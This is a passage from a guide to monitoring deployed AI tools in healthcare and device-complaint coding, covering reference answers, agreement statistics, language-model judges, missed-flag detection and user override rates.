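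Checkers may also be too willing to accept a reported error. Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to review errors that the AI models had confirmed, mixed with others that the models had rejected. The clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones to be genuine. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the flags were accurate or the clinicians accepted whatever they were asked to check. *RadMatch* (2026), which presents an automatic checker for radiology reports, likewise describes its results only as the share of decisions that experts upheld on review, which is a weaker test than agreement with an expert who reads unaided.

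### Measuring agreement between checkers

Two specialists should independently check some of the same cases each month. The share on which they agree is a poor guide when errors are rare, because two people who mark almost everything as correct will agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two specialists each mark 4 of 100 codes as wrong, but only 2 of these are the same codes. They agree on 96 of the 100 cases. They would agree on about 92 by chance, so κ is 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each specialist accepts half of the codes that the other marks as wrong, so changing specialists could shift the trend.

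*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. The paper recommends deciding in advance what a disagreement means. Checkers should resolve disagreements over questions that have a right answer, such as whether a note contains an emergency instruction. When they can reasonably differ, as on whether a note is complete enough, the audit should keep all the ratings and report their range.

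Each result then goes into the record with the tool's version, the checker's name and the version of the checking instructions. The tool's version can be hard to find. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes and could only date the notes, most to August 2026 and the rest to June. A company should therefore require version numbers in its contract with the supplier.

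### Where the reference answer comes from

An expert can re-read almost any case within days, so re-reading is the most practical source of reference answers for a monthly audit. But the expert may miss the same findings as the tool. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast lesions that are difficult for both radiologists and AI. If the expert and the tool both miss a lesion, the audit counts the case as correct.

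A later test or outcome doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the case. When the pump company's laboratory takes a pump apart and finds a dead battery, that finding settles what the code should have been. But few pumps come back, and the tool may influence which ones do. If the company asks mainly for pumps whose complaints the tool coded as "battery", the laboratory will find pumps wrongly coded "battery" but few battery faults that the tool coded as something else. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in medicine, called verification bias, where a test result affects whether the patient gets the biopsy that would confirm it.

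The easiest source of reference answers is a record that already exists. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found in interviews that comparing AI results with radiologists' reports is fairly common because it is simple. However, a radiologist who saw the AI result before writing the report is no more independent than a checker who has seen the tool's answer. At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues use specialists' corrections to study the errors of three algorithms that outline organs and other structures. These corrections require no extra work, but they aren't independent either, because a specialist who starts from the algorithm's outline may leave small errors in place.

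### When acting on a warning changes the outcome

Outcomes are a misleading reference when people act on the tool's predictions. Machine-learning researchers call this performativity. Feng and colleagues study it with a tool that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to these predictions by booking an early follow-up appointment.

Suppose such a tool flags 200 patients, 100 of whom would return under ordinary care, so its warnings are right half the time. The hospital gives all 200 an early appointment, which prevents 40 of the returns. An audit then finds that only 60 of the 200 came back and puts the accuracy of the warnings at 30%. More effective follow-up would lower this figure further. If doctors ignored the warnings in the first year and acted on them in the second, the measured accuracy would fall from 50% to 30% even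 though the tool had not changed.

The bias can have the opposite effect on patients whom the tool rates as low risk. A doctor who is worried about one of them may book an appointment anyway, and if the appointment prevents a return to hospital, the audit counts the low-risk rating as correct. Feng and colleagues warn that measured accuracy will tend to be too low for warnings and too high for low-risk ratings.

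They consider two kinds of data for correcting this bias. One comes from ordinary care, where analysts adjust for each patient's chance of getting the follow-up. Some performance measures can be estimated this way only if patients of every kind sometimes go without follow-up. The other comes from assigning follow-up at random, which removes the bias but is acceptable only if doctors are genuinely unsure whether follow-up helps. The pump company avoids the problem because its experts re-read the text of each complaint, which the company's response doesn't change.

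### What audits of medical imaging tools found

One of the largest published audits covers Google's AI tool for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. The tool had screened about 600,000 people in India. Roughly once a quarter, staff drew about 400 images at random from all uses of the tool, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 4,537 patients from the largest partner, at 45 sites between 2019 and mid-2023. The tool identified 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases, the most advanced stages, and gave false alarms for 3.6% of the other gradable images.

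The four advanced cases that it graded too low were all graded "moderate", which still led to a referral, so every patient with advanced disease in the audit was referred. Because the audit included only 146 advanced cases, the true rate of missed referrals among such cases could still be as high as about 2%.

The accuracy figures are probably a little high. The audit left out images on which the graders could not agree, which are likely to be the hardest, and the figures cover only images clear enough to grade. The tool rejected 20.9% of images as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists, and each rejection leads to a referral. The study also can't show drift, because it pools more than four years of results. At the rate the study found, the audit would catch the tool undergrading an advanced case about once a year, which is too rare to chart.

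Moscow audits its tools more often. Each month, experts review 80 randomly chosen brain scans for each AI tool that looks for bleeding. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,409 scans checked between April 2022 and December 2024. Together, three tools missed 4.1% of bleeds and gave false alarms on almost 13% of scans without one. These combined figures don't show that one tool had a false-alarm rate of about 25%, compared with 9% and 8% for the others, or that its rate improved over time.

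The Moscow experts may have missed some bleeds that both the AI tools and the original radiologists had also missed. They counted no such bleeds, as the radiologists had found all 45 that the tools missed and the tools had found all 12 that the radiologists missed. But the experts could see the AI result and the radiologist's report, and they were least likely to notice a bleed when both called the scan clear.

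The Moscow mammography audit that Vasilev and colleagues describe checked 20 studies a month at first and 80 when more staff time became available. An expert radiologist scored the tool's markings and its interpretation from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 63.4% to 72.0% while the developer updated the tool in response to feedback. This average combines badly placed markings with wrong interpretations, which differ in severity. Only one radiologist scored the studies at a time, so a change of radiologist could also have affected the average.

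### What tests of AI scribes found

Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3% of the scribes' notes under their strict standard. The figure was 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a linked patient record might have prevented. One note gave half the prescribed dose of paracetamol, and another replaced ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug. Notes from two of the three products included physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

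These consultations were recordings and invented scenarios. The share of notes with an error depended heavily on the material, ranging from 13.5% in one group of consultations to 43.4% in another, so the 31.3% figure is a poor estimate for any particular clinic. Replaying the same recordings after every update would still be useful, because a change in the errors could then come only from the scribe, its random variation or the checking.

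Ontario used a much smaller test when it chose which scribes its doctors could buy through the province. The 20 suppliers it approved had all received the same two simulated recordings, and the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports their results. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented information. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording.

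According to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the responsible minister replied that the errors occurred in testing, not in appointments with patients. Two recordings can't establish an error rate for clinics. The suppliers also produced their notes offline, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. But errors this common across products are a strong reason to audit real notes, which is the only way to learn whether patients are affected.

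### Language models as checkers

Expert reading is usually the main cost of an audit, so some organisations use one AI model to grade another's output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* calls the grading model an AI judge. It reports that one supplier's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, far more than clinicians can review. It adds that a modest number of clinicians' judgments can calibrate a judge, which can then assess thousands of cases. For brain scans, *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes using a group of models to check a bleed-detection tool as it works, because labelling scans takes radiologists so much work.

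Using a judge can greatly reduce how much experts need to review. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used one to score a maternal-health chatbot's answers to 781 real questions from users in India, while clinicians reviewed 59 items. But early versions of the judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because they penalised answers for expressing uncertainty.

A judge's count is not itself an error rate. Suppose the pump company has a judge grade all 10,500 codes in a month when 210 are wrong. The judge catches 80% of the wrong codes, or 168, and wrongly rejects 3% of the correct ones, or 309. It reports 477 errors, a rate of 4.5%, although the true rate is 2%. If the company knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the figure:

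true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (4.54 − 3)/(80 − 3), or 2%. The company can estimate the judge's detection and false-alarm rates from its blind random audit. But a monthly audit of 400 contains only about 8 wrong codes, so estimating the detection rate reliably takes many months.

Judges are poor at detecting some errors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a test in which eight judge designs detected added or altered content well but recognised notes with a missing fact little better than chance. In a study of a children's decision-support system, judges instructed to pass or fail each answer passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians considered unsafe.

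High overall agreement can hide such failures. The paper gives an invented example of 100 notes, 5 of them unsafe. One judge passes every note, and another rejects all 5 unsafe notes but also 5 safe ones. Both agree with clinicians on 95 notes. Kappa is 0 for the first judge and 0.64 for the second, but another common measure, Gwet's AC1, is about 0.95 for both. An audit should therefore report how many errors the judge missed and how many false alarms it raised, along with any summary measure.

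The judge can drift too. Suppose its supplier updates the model and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 3% to 4%, so that it reports 580 errors instead of 477. If the company still corrects for the old rate, it will conclude that the tool's error rate has risen from 2% to 3.3%, even though only the judge has changed.

To detect this, the company can regularly have the judge grade a fixed set of old complaints for which experts have supplied the answers. If its grades change, the judge has changed. But a stable result doesn't prove that the judge can handle new kinds of complaint, such as those about the home pump, so specialists must also check a random sample of new cases without seeing the judge's grades.

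Disagreements on these fresh cases would go into the risk-adjusted CUSUM described earlier. The paper proposed this method in November 2026, and it still needs testing in practice. In the pump example, the specialist and the judge would disagree on about 13 of 400 codes before the supplier's update and 17 after it. If the CUSUM signalled, the fixed set would help to explain why, because a change in the judge's grades on that set would suggest that the judge had changed, rather than the tool or the complaints.

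A judge becomes less trustworthy as a monitor when the company also uses it to improve the tool. If staff try many sets of instructions and keep the one with the highest score, they will tend to favour versions whose errors the judge misses, so the score can rise while the tool gets worse. The paper recommends that independent assessors compare the new version with the old one on cases not used to develop it, without knowing which version produced which output or how the judge scored it.

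## Missed signals: finding what the tool did not flag

The monthly audit of category codes would find few of the missed flags, even if the checkers looked for them too. Suppose the pump company's tool fails to flag 50 complaints a month that the safety specialist should see. A random sample of 400 from the 10,500 complaints would include about two of them. The other quality records may not show any of the missed flags, because a reviewer can't override a warning that never appeared, and few people complain about a warning they didn't know to expect.

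The company therefore has to search for missed signals. It can reread a sample of unflagged complaints, run known cases through the tool, watch for a fall in the number of flags, and trace later injuries back to complaints the tool did not flag.

### Why users seldom report a missing warning

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four faults in the alerts that doctors saw at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The alerts followed fixed rules and did not use AI. After one software upgrade, reminders appeared for the wrong patients, including reminders for mammograms and Pap smears in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy. Many users reported this immediately. In two other cases, an alert that should have appeared no longer did, and each fault lasted more than two years.

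The same researchers surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospital software. Twenty-four had learned of alert faults from users, and only six from reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. The sample was small and not representative, but it suggests that hospitals rely mainly on users, who seldom report missing alerts.

Users record an AI tool's misses if they examine every case anyway. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which people reading scans can rate any AI result and give a reason for a bad rating. The most common reason was a missed finding, cited in 41 of 140 negative ratings. Such records are still incomplete because readers can overlook the same findings as the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites evidence from small or non-randomised studies that readers'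 accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

At the pump company, a button marked "should have been flagged" would let reviewers record the misses they happen to notice while checking codes. The count would depend on how alert the reviewers were, so it could not be used to estimate the tool's miss rate.

### Missed cases and missed patterns

In drug safety, a "signal" usually means a pattern across many reports suggesting that a drug may be causing harm. A missed signal in that sense differs from a single case that an AI tool failed to flag.

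Suppose twelve hospitals each report that a pump ran slightly fast after a battery change. No patient was hurt, and none of the complaints needs a flag by itself, but together they suggest a design fault. The tool assesses one complaint at a time, so it could correctly leave all twelve unflagged and the company would still miss the pattern. To find such patterns, analysts need to compare counts across all 10,500 complaints. If they look only at flagged complaints, they will miss any pattern among the kinds of case the tool fails to flag.

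### Rereading a sample of unflagged complaints

The most direct way to find missed cases is for a safety specialist to reread a random sample of the 10,000 unflagged complaints. Suppose the specialist reads 300 and finds none that needed a flag. The tool may still have missed some. If a share *p* of the unflagged complaints needed a flag, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest *p* that would still produce an empty sample at least 5% of the time comes from

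(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* = 1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the tool missed no more than about 1% of the unflagged complaints, or 100 of 10,000.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper limit after *n* cases with no miss is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 when a drug trial has found no cases of a side effect.

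Because reportable complaints are rare, even a 1% miss rate can mean the tool missed a large share of them. If all 500 flagged complaints were true cases and the tool missed another 100, it caught 500 of 600, or 83%. Many flags are probably false alarms, which lowers the share caught. If the specialist confirms only 200 of the 500, the tool may have caught as few as 200 of 300, or 67%. The table applies the rule of three to other sample sizes.

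| Unflagged complaints reread, no miss found | Misses still possible among 10,000 | Lowest share caught if 500 flags were true | Lowest share caught if 200 flags were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 63% | 40% |
| 300 | 100 | 83% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 94% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 98% | 95% |

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact limit that accounts for batch size. It also uses a stricter standard, allowing a 2.5% chance of drawing a sample with no misses instead of 5%. For a sample of 300 complaints from 10,000, the formula allows up to 120 misses, so the tool may have caught as few as 81% of cases even if every flag was correct.

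Their method has experts check every flagged case and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The pump company already does the first half. When the sample does contain misses, analysts must scale them up before combining the two groups. Suppose the specialist confirms 200 of the flagged complaints and finds 2 misses among 300 unflagged ones. Those 2 misses represent about 67 among all 10,000 unflagged complaints, so the estimate is that the tool caught 200 of 267, or 75%. Without scaling, the estimate would be 200 of 202, or 99%. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, analysts who skipped the scaling overestimated the share caught by 13 percentage points on average.

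Even a correct estimate can be very imprecise. The researchers tested the method at Duke University's health system on an algorithm that searches patient records for recurrent breast cancer. Staff had already read all the records, so the researchers knew that the algorithm had found 68 of the 108 recurrences within three years, or 63%. They then drew 500 samples of 125 unflagged patients and used each to estimate the share of recurrences the algorithm had found. The middle 95% of the estimates ran from 45% to 87%. A typical sample contained about two of the 40 missed patients, and a sample with two gives an estimate of 64%. A sample with one gives 78%, and a sample with three gives 54%.

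This imprecision makes a monthly sample slow to reveal drift. If the pump company's tool went from missing 20 complaints a month to missing 60, the expected number of misses in a sample of 300 would rise only from 0.6 to 1.8. Even after the decline, the specialist would find no misses in about one month out of six. Combining a year of samples gives a much better estimate, but it averages the whole year and may hide a decline that began in November.

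### Choosing which unflagged cases to read

A specialist who reviews a random sample spends most of the time on complaints that plainly needed no flag. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that random sampling is unbiased but imprecise when errors are rare, and discusses designs that sample more heavily where the model is likely to be wrong. Many AI tools give each case a score and flag those above a threshold, so the cases just below it are an obvious place to look.

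*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this idea on a text classifier. With 600 items chosen at random, estimates of the share of true cases found had a spread of 0.034. With 60 items from each of ten bands of the model's score, the spread fell to 0.014. Tang and colleagues found much smaller benefits. Sampling by risk score reduced the typical error by about 4% in simulations where the score was a strong guide to the misses, and did not consistently help at Duke. The gain depends on how well the score locates the misses, and cases that a tool confidently misses will have low scores.

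When reviewers sample some kinds of reports more heavily than others, analysts must weight the results. In *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a model searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, and people read extra reports of the kinds most likely to help estimate the error rates. Among 28 reports that the model had called negative, they found one miss, or 3.6%. After weighting, that miss represented about 5 of nearly 1,500 reports, or 0.3%. This estimate is still very uncertain because it rests on a single miss.

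Concentrating on likely misses also leaves less evidence about the other cases. Suppose the pump company's specialist reads 200 of the 1,000 complaints nearest the threshold and only 100 of the other 9,000. The 200 contain 4 misses, which suggests about 20 among the 1,000. The 100 contain none, but by the rule of three, up to 270 of the 9,000 could still be misses. The sample helps the specialist find misses to investigate, but it can't show that the low-scoring complaints contain few of them.

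A second AI model can also choose which cases to review. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with the radiologists' written reports and found 5,289 discrepancies. An outside radiologist judged 47 of these to be important misses, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. Radiologists made these misses, but a company could check an AI tool the same way. The check would find real misses along with many false leads, but it would not find misses that both the tool and the second model made.

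### Running known cases through the tool

The company can keep a set of complaints that are known to need a flag and run them through the tool every month and after every update. Suppose the old version flags all 200 complaints in the set and the new version flags 192. This test reveals the drop quickly and with little effort, whereas a random sample of new complaints might take months to show the same decline.

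The result depends heavily on which cases are in the set. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, from January 2026, compared two versions of a commercial tool that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Among cancers found at screening, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% and the older one to 87.1%. Among interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal screening result, the newer version gave the top score to 44.5% and the older one to 45.0%. A test set made only of cancers found at screening would suggest a clear improvement that did not extend to the harder cases.

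The pump company faces the same problem. The tool flagged most of the reportable complaints in the company's files, so it will do well on them. The set should also include cases found in other ways, such as through a hospital's follow-up call, an inspector or the specialist's rereading. Even then, the share the tool catches measures its performance on this set, not on this month's complaints.

Like the fixed set for checking an AI judge, this set can't reveal problems with new kinds of complaint, so the company should keep adding recent cases. The company should also withhold the set from the tool's developers so that they don't tune the tool to it.

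How test cases reach the tool also matters. If a new web form cuts off complaints after 200 characters, testing with old complaints stored in full will not reveal the fault. Wright and colleagues recommend testing alerts, including those nobody meant to alter, in the live system after any related change and after major upgrades. The pump company could submit a few invented complaints through its real web form, labeled as tests so that nobody reports them to a regulator, and check that they reach the safety specialist.

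### Watching for a fall in the number of flags

Another check uses the tool's log and requires no rereading. If the number of flags falls while the number of complaints stays the same, the tool may be missing cases. The best-known example comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital.

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often impairs thyroid function. The hospital's software therefore reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule behind the alert. The alert still worked for patients who were already taking amiodarone, because they kept the old code, but not for anyone who started the drug after the change.

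For the first year the fault had no visible effect, because the alert was not due for new patients until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them. In February 2013, more than three years after the change, one of the researchers demonstrating the software chose this alert as an example, and it failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed the fault the next day.

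Wright and colleagues estimated the number of missed alerts by fitting a trend to the periods when the alert worked. They expected 33,293 alerts during the fault, but the software produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. The number of patients who went without a reminder was smaller, because the same alert could appear several times for one person. A check with known cases might not have found the fault, since an old test patient with code 40 would still have triggered the alert.

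The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and quickly noticed another failure. An alert recommending lead tests for two-year-olds had stopped for 850 days, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four continued as usual. Someone had added conditions about gender and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident, and left the values blank, so the rule could never apply. The team estimated that about 177,000 alerts had failed to appear.

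### The Oregon study of 226 alerts

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) systematically looked for alert malfunctions at Oregon Health and Science University. They examined how often each of 226 rule-based alerts appeared over five years, using 8,300 months of combined alert data. An expert who inspected graphs of these frequencies found 21 unusual patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and the researchers could not explain the other nine. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had previously noticed any of the four malfunctions.

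In three of the four malfunctions, alerts failed to appear. A change to a list of drugs reduced alerts about a blood thinner from at least 60 a month to fewer than 10. A reminder to give flu vaccine before discharge did not appear for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave. An alert about missing height measurements, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses, stopped after the hospital closed the department's entry in its software. The fourth malfunction doubled the number of alerts about heart patients' medication.

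The researchers also applied control charts, but only 154 of the 226 alerts had a stable enough history for this method. The charts could assess 19 of the 21 unusual patterns and detected 18 of them. They also flagged 44 alerts that the expert had considered normal, so only 29% of their signals matched the expert's judgment. These figures measure agreement with one expert, and both the expert and the charts may have missed some malfunctions. The flu alert shows one limitation of the charts, because its normal count changes with the season. The company would need to compare such an alert's count with the same month in earlier years.

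Some of the nine unexplained patterns may also have been malfunctions. The software overwrote old versions of each rule, so investigators could not always see what had changed several years earlier. They thought these patterns would have been much easier to explain if someone had noticed them at the time.

### What a count of flags can show about an AI tool

The Brigham and Oregon studies are now old, and their alerts followed fixed rules. An AI tool can fail in the same way when its data supply breaks, as happened with the two Mayo Clinic algorithms whose weekly runs fell to zero. But it can also get worse at recognising one kind of case while still flagging others, which causes a much smaller fall in total flags.

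At the pump company, the number of flags in a month varies by chance between about 435 and 565. A fault that removed 50 flags would leave 450, which is within that range, so a control chart would probably not signal that month. A CUSUM would detect a lasting fall of that size sooner. With either method, the fall could mean that the tool is missing cases or that fewer patients are being harmed, so a signal should prompt the specialist to reread more unflagged complaints.

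False alarms can also hide misses. If an update causes the tool to miss 40 more reportable complaints but also to flag 40 more harmless ones, the total number of flags stays at 500. The company should therefore also chart how many flags the specialist confirms. In this example, that number would fall from 200 to 160, a clear warning unless injuries have fallen too.

### Tracing later harm back to unflagged cases

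Later events sometimes reveal what a tool missed. Breast screening programmes have long used interval cancers to identify misses, and *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes their rate as a key indicator of a programme's quality.

The strongest evidence on AI and interval cancers comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden with almost 106,000 women. In one group, an AI tool scored each mammogram and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the main result in January 2026:

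| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the trial showed that screening with AI was not unacceptably worse. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Sánchez adds that the AI group's radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

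This is good evidence that introducing the tool did not lead to many more missed cancers, but the method is much less useful for detecting drift. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports about 53,000 women in each group, which implies only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 31 interval cancers, and its yearly control chart would not signal until the number reached 48, an increase of more than half.

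The results also arrive late. MASAI finished enrolling women in December 2022 and reported its interval cancers more than three years later. The trial used version 1.7 of the AI tool, and the January 2026 comparison of software versions already covered version 2.1. A hospital that waits for outcomes may learn that a version was faulty only after replacing it.

Some interval cancers grow after the mammogram, so they are not misses. Doctors can separate these from misses by rereading the earlier images. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) reports such a review for 429 women in southern Sweden. Two experienced radiologists sorted the earlier mammograms into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs, and those where the first readers had missed the cancer. A hospital that monitors an AI tool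 could do the same and count as misses only the cancers that were visible on the images the tool read.

Outcomes are known sooner for some other conditions, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model that hospitals were already using. In an independent test, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 means it ranks patients no better than chance and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. Sánchez notes that routine use had not revealed this poor performance.

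Each month, the pump company could search for serious injuries it learned about from a hospital, lawsuit or regulator, then use the pump's serial number to find earlier complaints about the same device. If the tool left one of those complaints unflagged, the specialist would decide whether its text at the time warranted a flag. This can uncover the most serious misses, but it can't show how many there were, because many harmed patients never appear in a later record that names the pump.

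### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Missed signals are especially hard to find when an AI tool completes cases alone. Oxipit's ChestLink examines adult chest X-rays to find those with no abnormal findings. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* states that the software reports and signs off confirmed normal X-rays "without a radiologist read". AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that the tool has European certification for this use. In the United Kingdom, however, a human must sign the report, so *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* concludes that the law currently prohibits fully autonomous reporting.

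Hospitals can compare an AI tool with radiologists before they let it report chest X-rays alone. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes how a British team compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 reports by clinicians. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of another tool at five British hospital sites. In a silent trial, the software processes real patients' images, but nobody uses its results. Radiologists still read every X-ray, so the researchers can identify what the tool missed. Once the tool works alone, this comparison stops for the X-rays it signs off, where a miss does the most harm.

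The tool may well miss fewer abnormal X-rays than radiologists do, but a good result before release doesn't rule out later drift. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a study of ChestLink on 1,100 abnormal and 429 normal X-rays, in which the software detected more of the abnormal ones than radiologists had in the original reports.

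Rereading a random sample of the cleared X-rays has the same statistical problem. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month and 1,000 are abnormal. The tool recognises 99% of the abnormal ones and clears half of the normal ones, in line with the performance that *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* cites. It therefore clears 4,510 X-rays, including 10 abnormal ones. If radiologists reread 300 of these, they have about an even chance of finding no misses. If the tool worsens and misses 30 a month, they will still find none in about one month out of eight.

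The hospital can add the X-rays it rereads to radiologists' ordinary worklists without marking them, so the radiologists don't know that the tool called them normal. The radiologists also keep seeing some normal X-rays, which helps them stay confident in recognising them. The hospital can also chart the share of X-rays that the tool calls normal. If this share rises from 45% to 50%, the patients may be healthier or the tool may be missing more disease, and radiologists should reread more of these X-rays to find out.

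Doctors who treat patients are another source of evidence. The British proposal would let them ask a radiologist to review any X-ray the AI had reported. A hospital could record how often the radiologist then finds something the AI missed, although doctors will ask only when a patient's symptoms make them doubt the report. The hospital could also search for patients whose later scans or cancer diagnoses conflict with a "normal" result.

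These other checks matter most where disease is rare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of chest X-rays with an abnormality at 1% to 20%. At 1%, a tool that recognises only 97% of abnormal X-rays would miss about 3 in the hospital's 10,000. Radiologists who reread 300 cleared X-rays a month would find none of the missed ones in about five months out of six. The hospital would therefore learn more from running several hundred known abnormal X-rays through the tool.

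## User overrides: rates, reasons and comments

A reviewer sees every category code, so each month the pump company gets 10,500 human judgments of the tool's work at no extra cost, while its audit covers only 400 codes and takes up specialists' time. The company can chart the override rate as soon as the month ends, but the rate is hard to interpret because it depends on the reviewers as well as the tool.

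### What counts as an override

A user can override a tool by rejecting its output, editing it or ignoring it. At the pump company, the safety specialist rejects a flag by deciding that the company does not have to report the complaint. A reviewer edits a code by changing "display" to "battery". Ignoring is more common with pop-up warnings, which a busy doctor can close without reading.

Organisations define overrides differently. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a review at the Mayo Clinic that counts an alert as overridden if the user neither accepts nor acknowledges it. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, clinicians must acknowledge each serious warning from an AI tool before they continue, so by Mayo's definition they would never override one, even if they changed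 nothing. Penda instead checks whether the problem is still there at the end of the visit.

Users can also postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that appeared 1,243 times for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, or 59.6%, and asked for a reminder at the next visit another 182 times. Counting these postponements as overrides would raise the rate to 74.3%.

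Partial acceptance is another difficulty. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* how clinicians responded to 1,000 serious warnings in a trial of Penda's tool. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A log that offers only "accepted" and "overridden" would misdescribe more than half of these responses.

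The pump company should therefore log the action itself (accepted, changed, rejected, postponed or no response) and calculate the override rate from the log. If it later changes its definition of an override, it can recalculate the rate for earlier months and avoid a false jump in the trend.

### Recording the reason

A user's reason for an override can help show whether the tool was wrong, but many hospitals' logs contain few useful reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined over four million overridden drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Users gave no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which gives no information about the alert. They typed their own reason for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

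The wording of the menu matters too. In 650 of the 742 overrides of the kidney alert, doctors chose one of the three most common options, which were to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These options describe what the doctor planned to do next, so they don't show whether the alert was correct.

The pump company's menu should ask what was wrong with the code. Four choices would cover most cases:

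- the code doesn't fit the complaint
- the code is acceptable but another is better
- the complaint gives too little information
- the coding rules have changed

A rise in the last of these would suggest concept drift, whereas a rise in the second might only mean that a new reviewer has different preferences. An optional comment box can cover everything else. Making comments compulsory would probably produce more meaningless entries like "Gjgfh".

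### What determines the override rate

Three quantities determine the override rate:

override rate = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*u*

Here *e* is the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong outputs that users catch, and *u* is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Overrides that catch a real error are therefore *e*·*d* of all outputs, and overrides that reject a correct output are (1 − *e*)·*u*.

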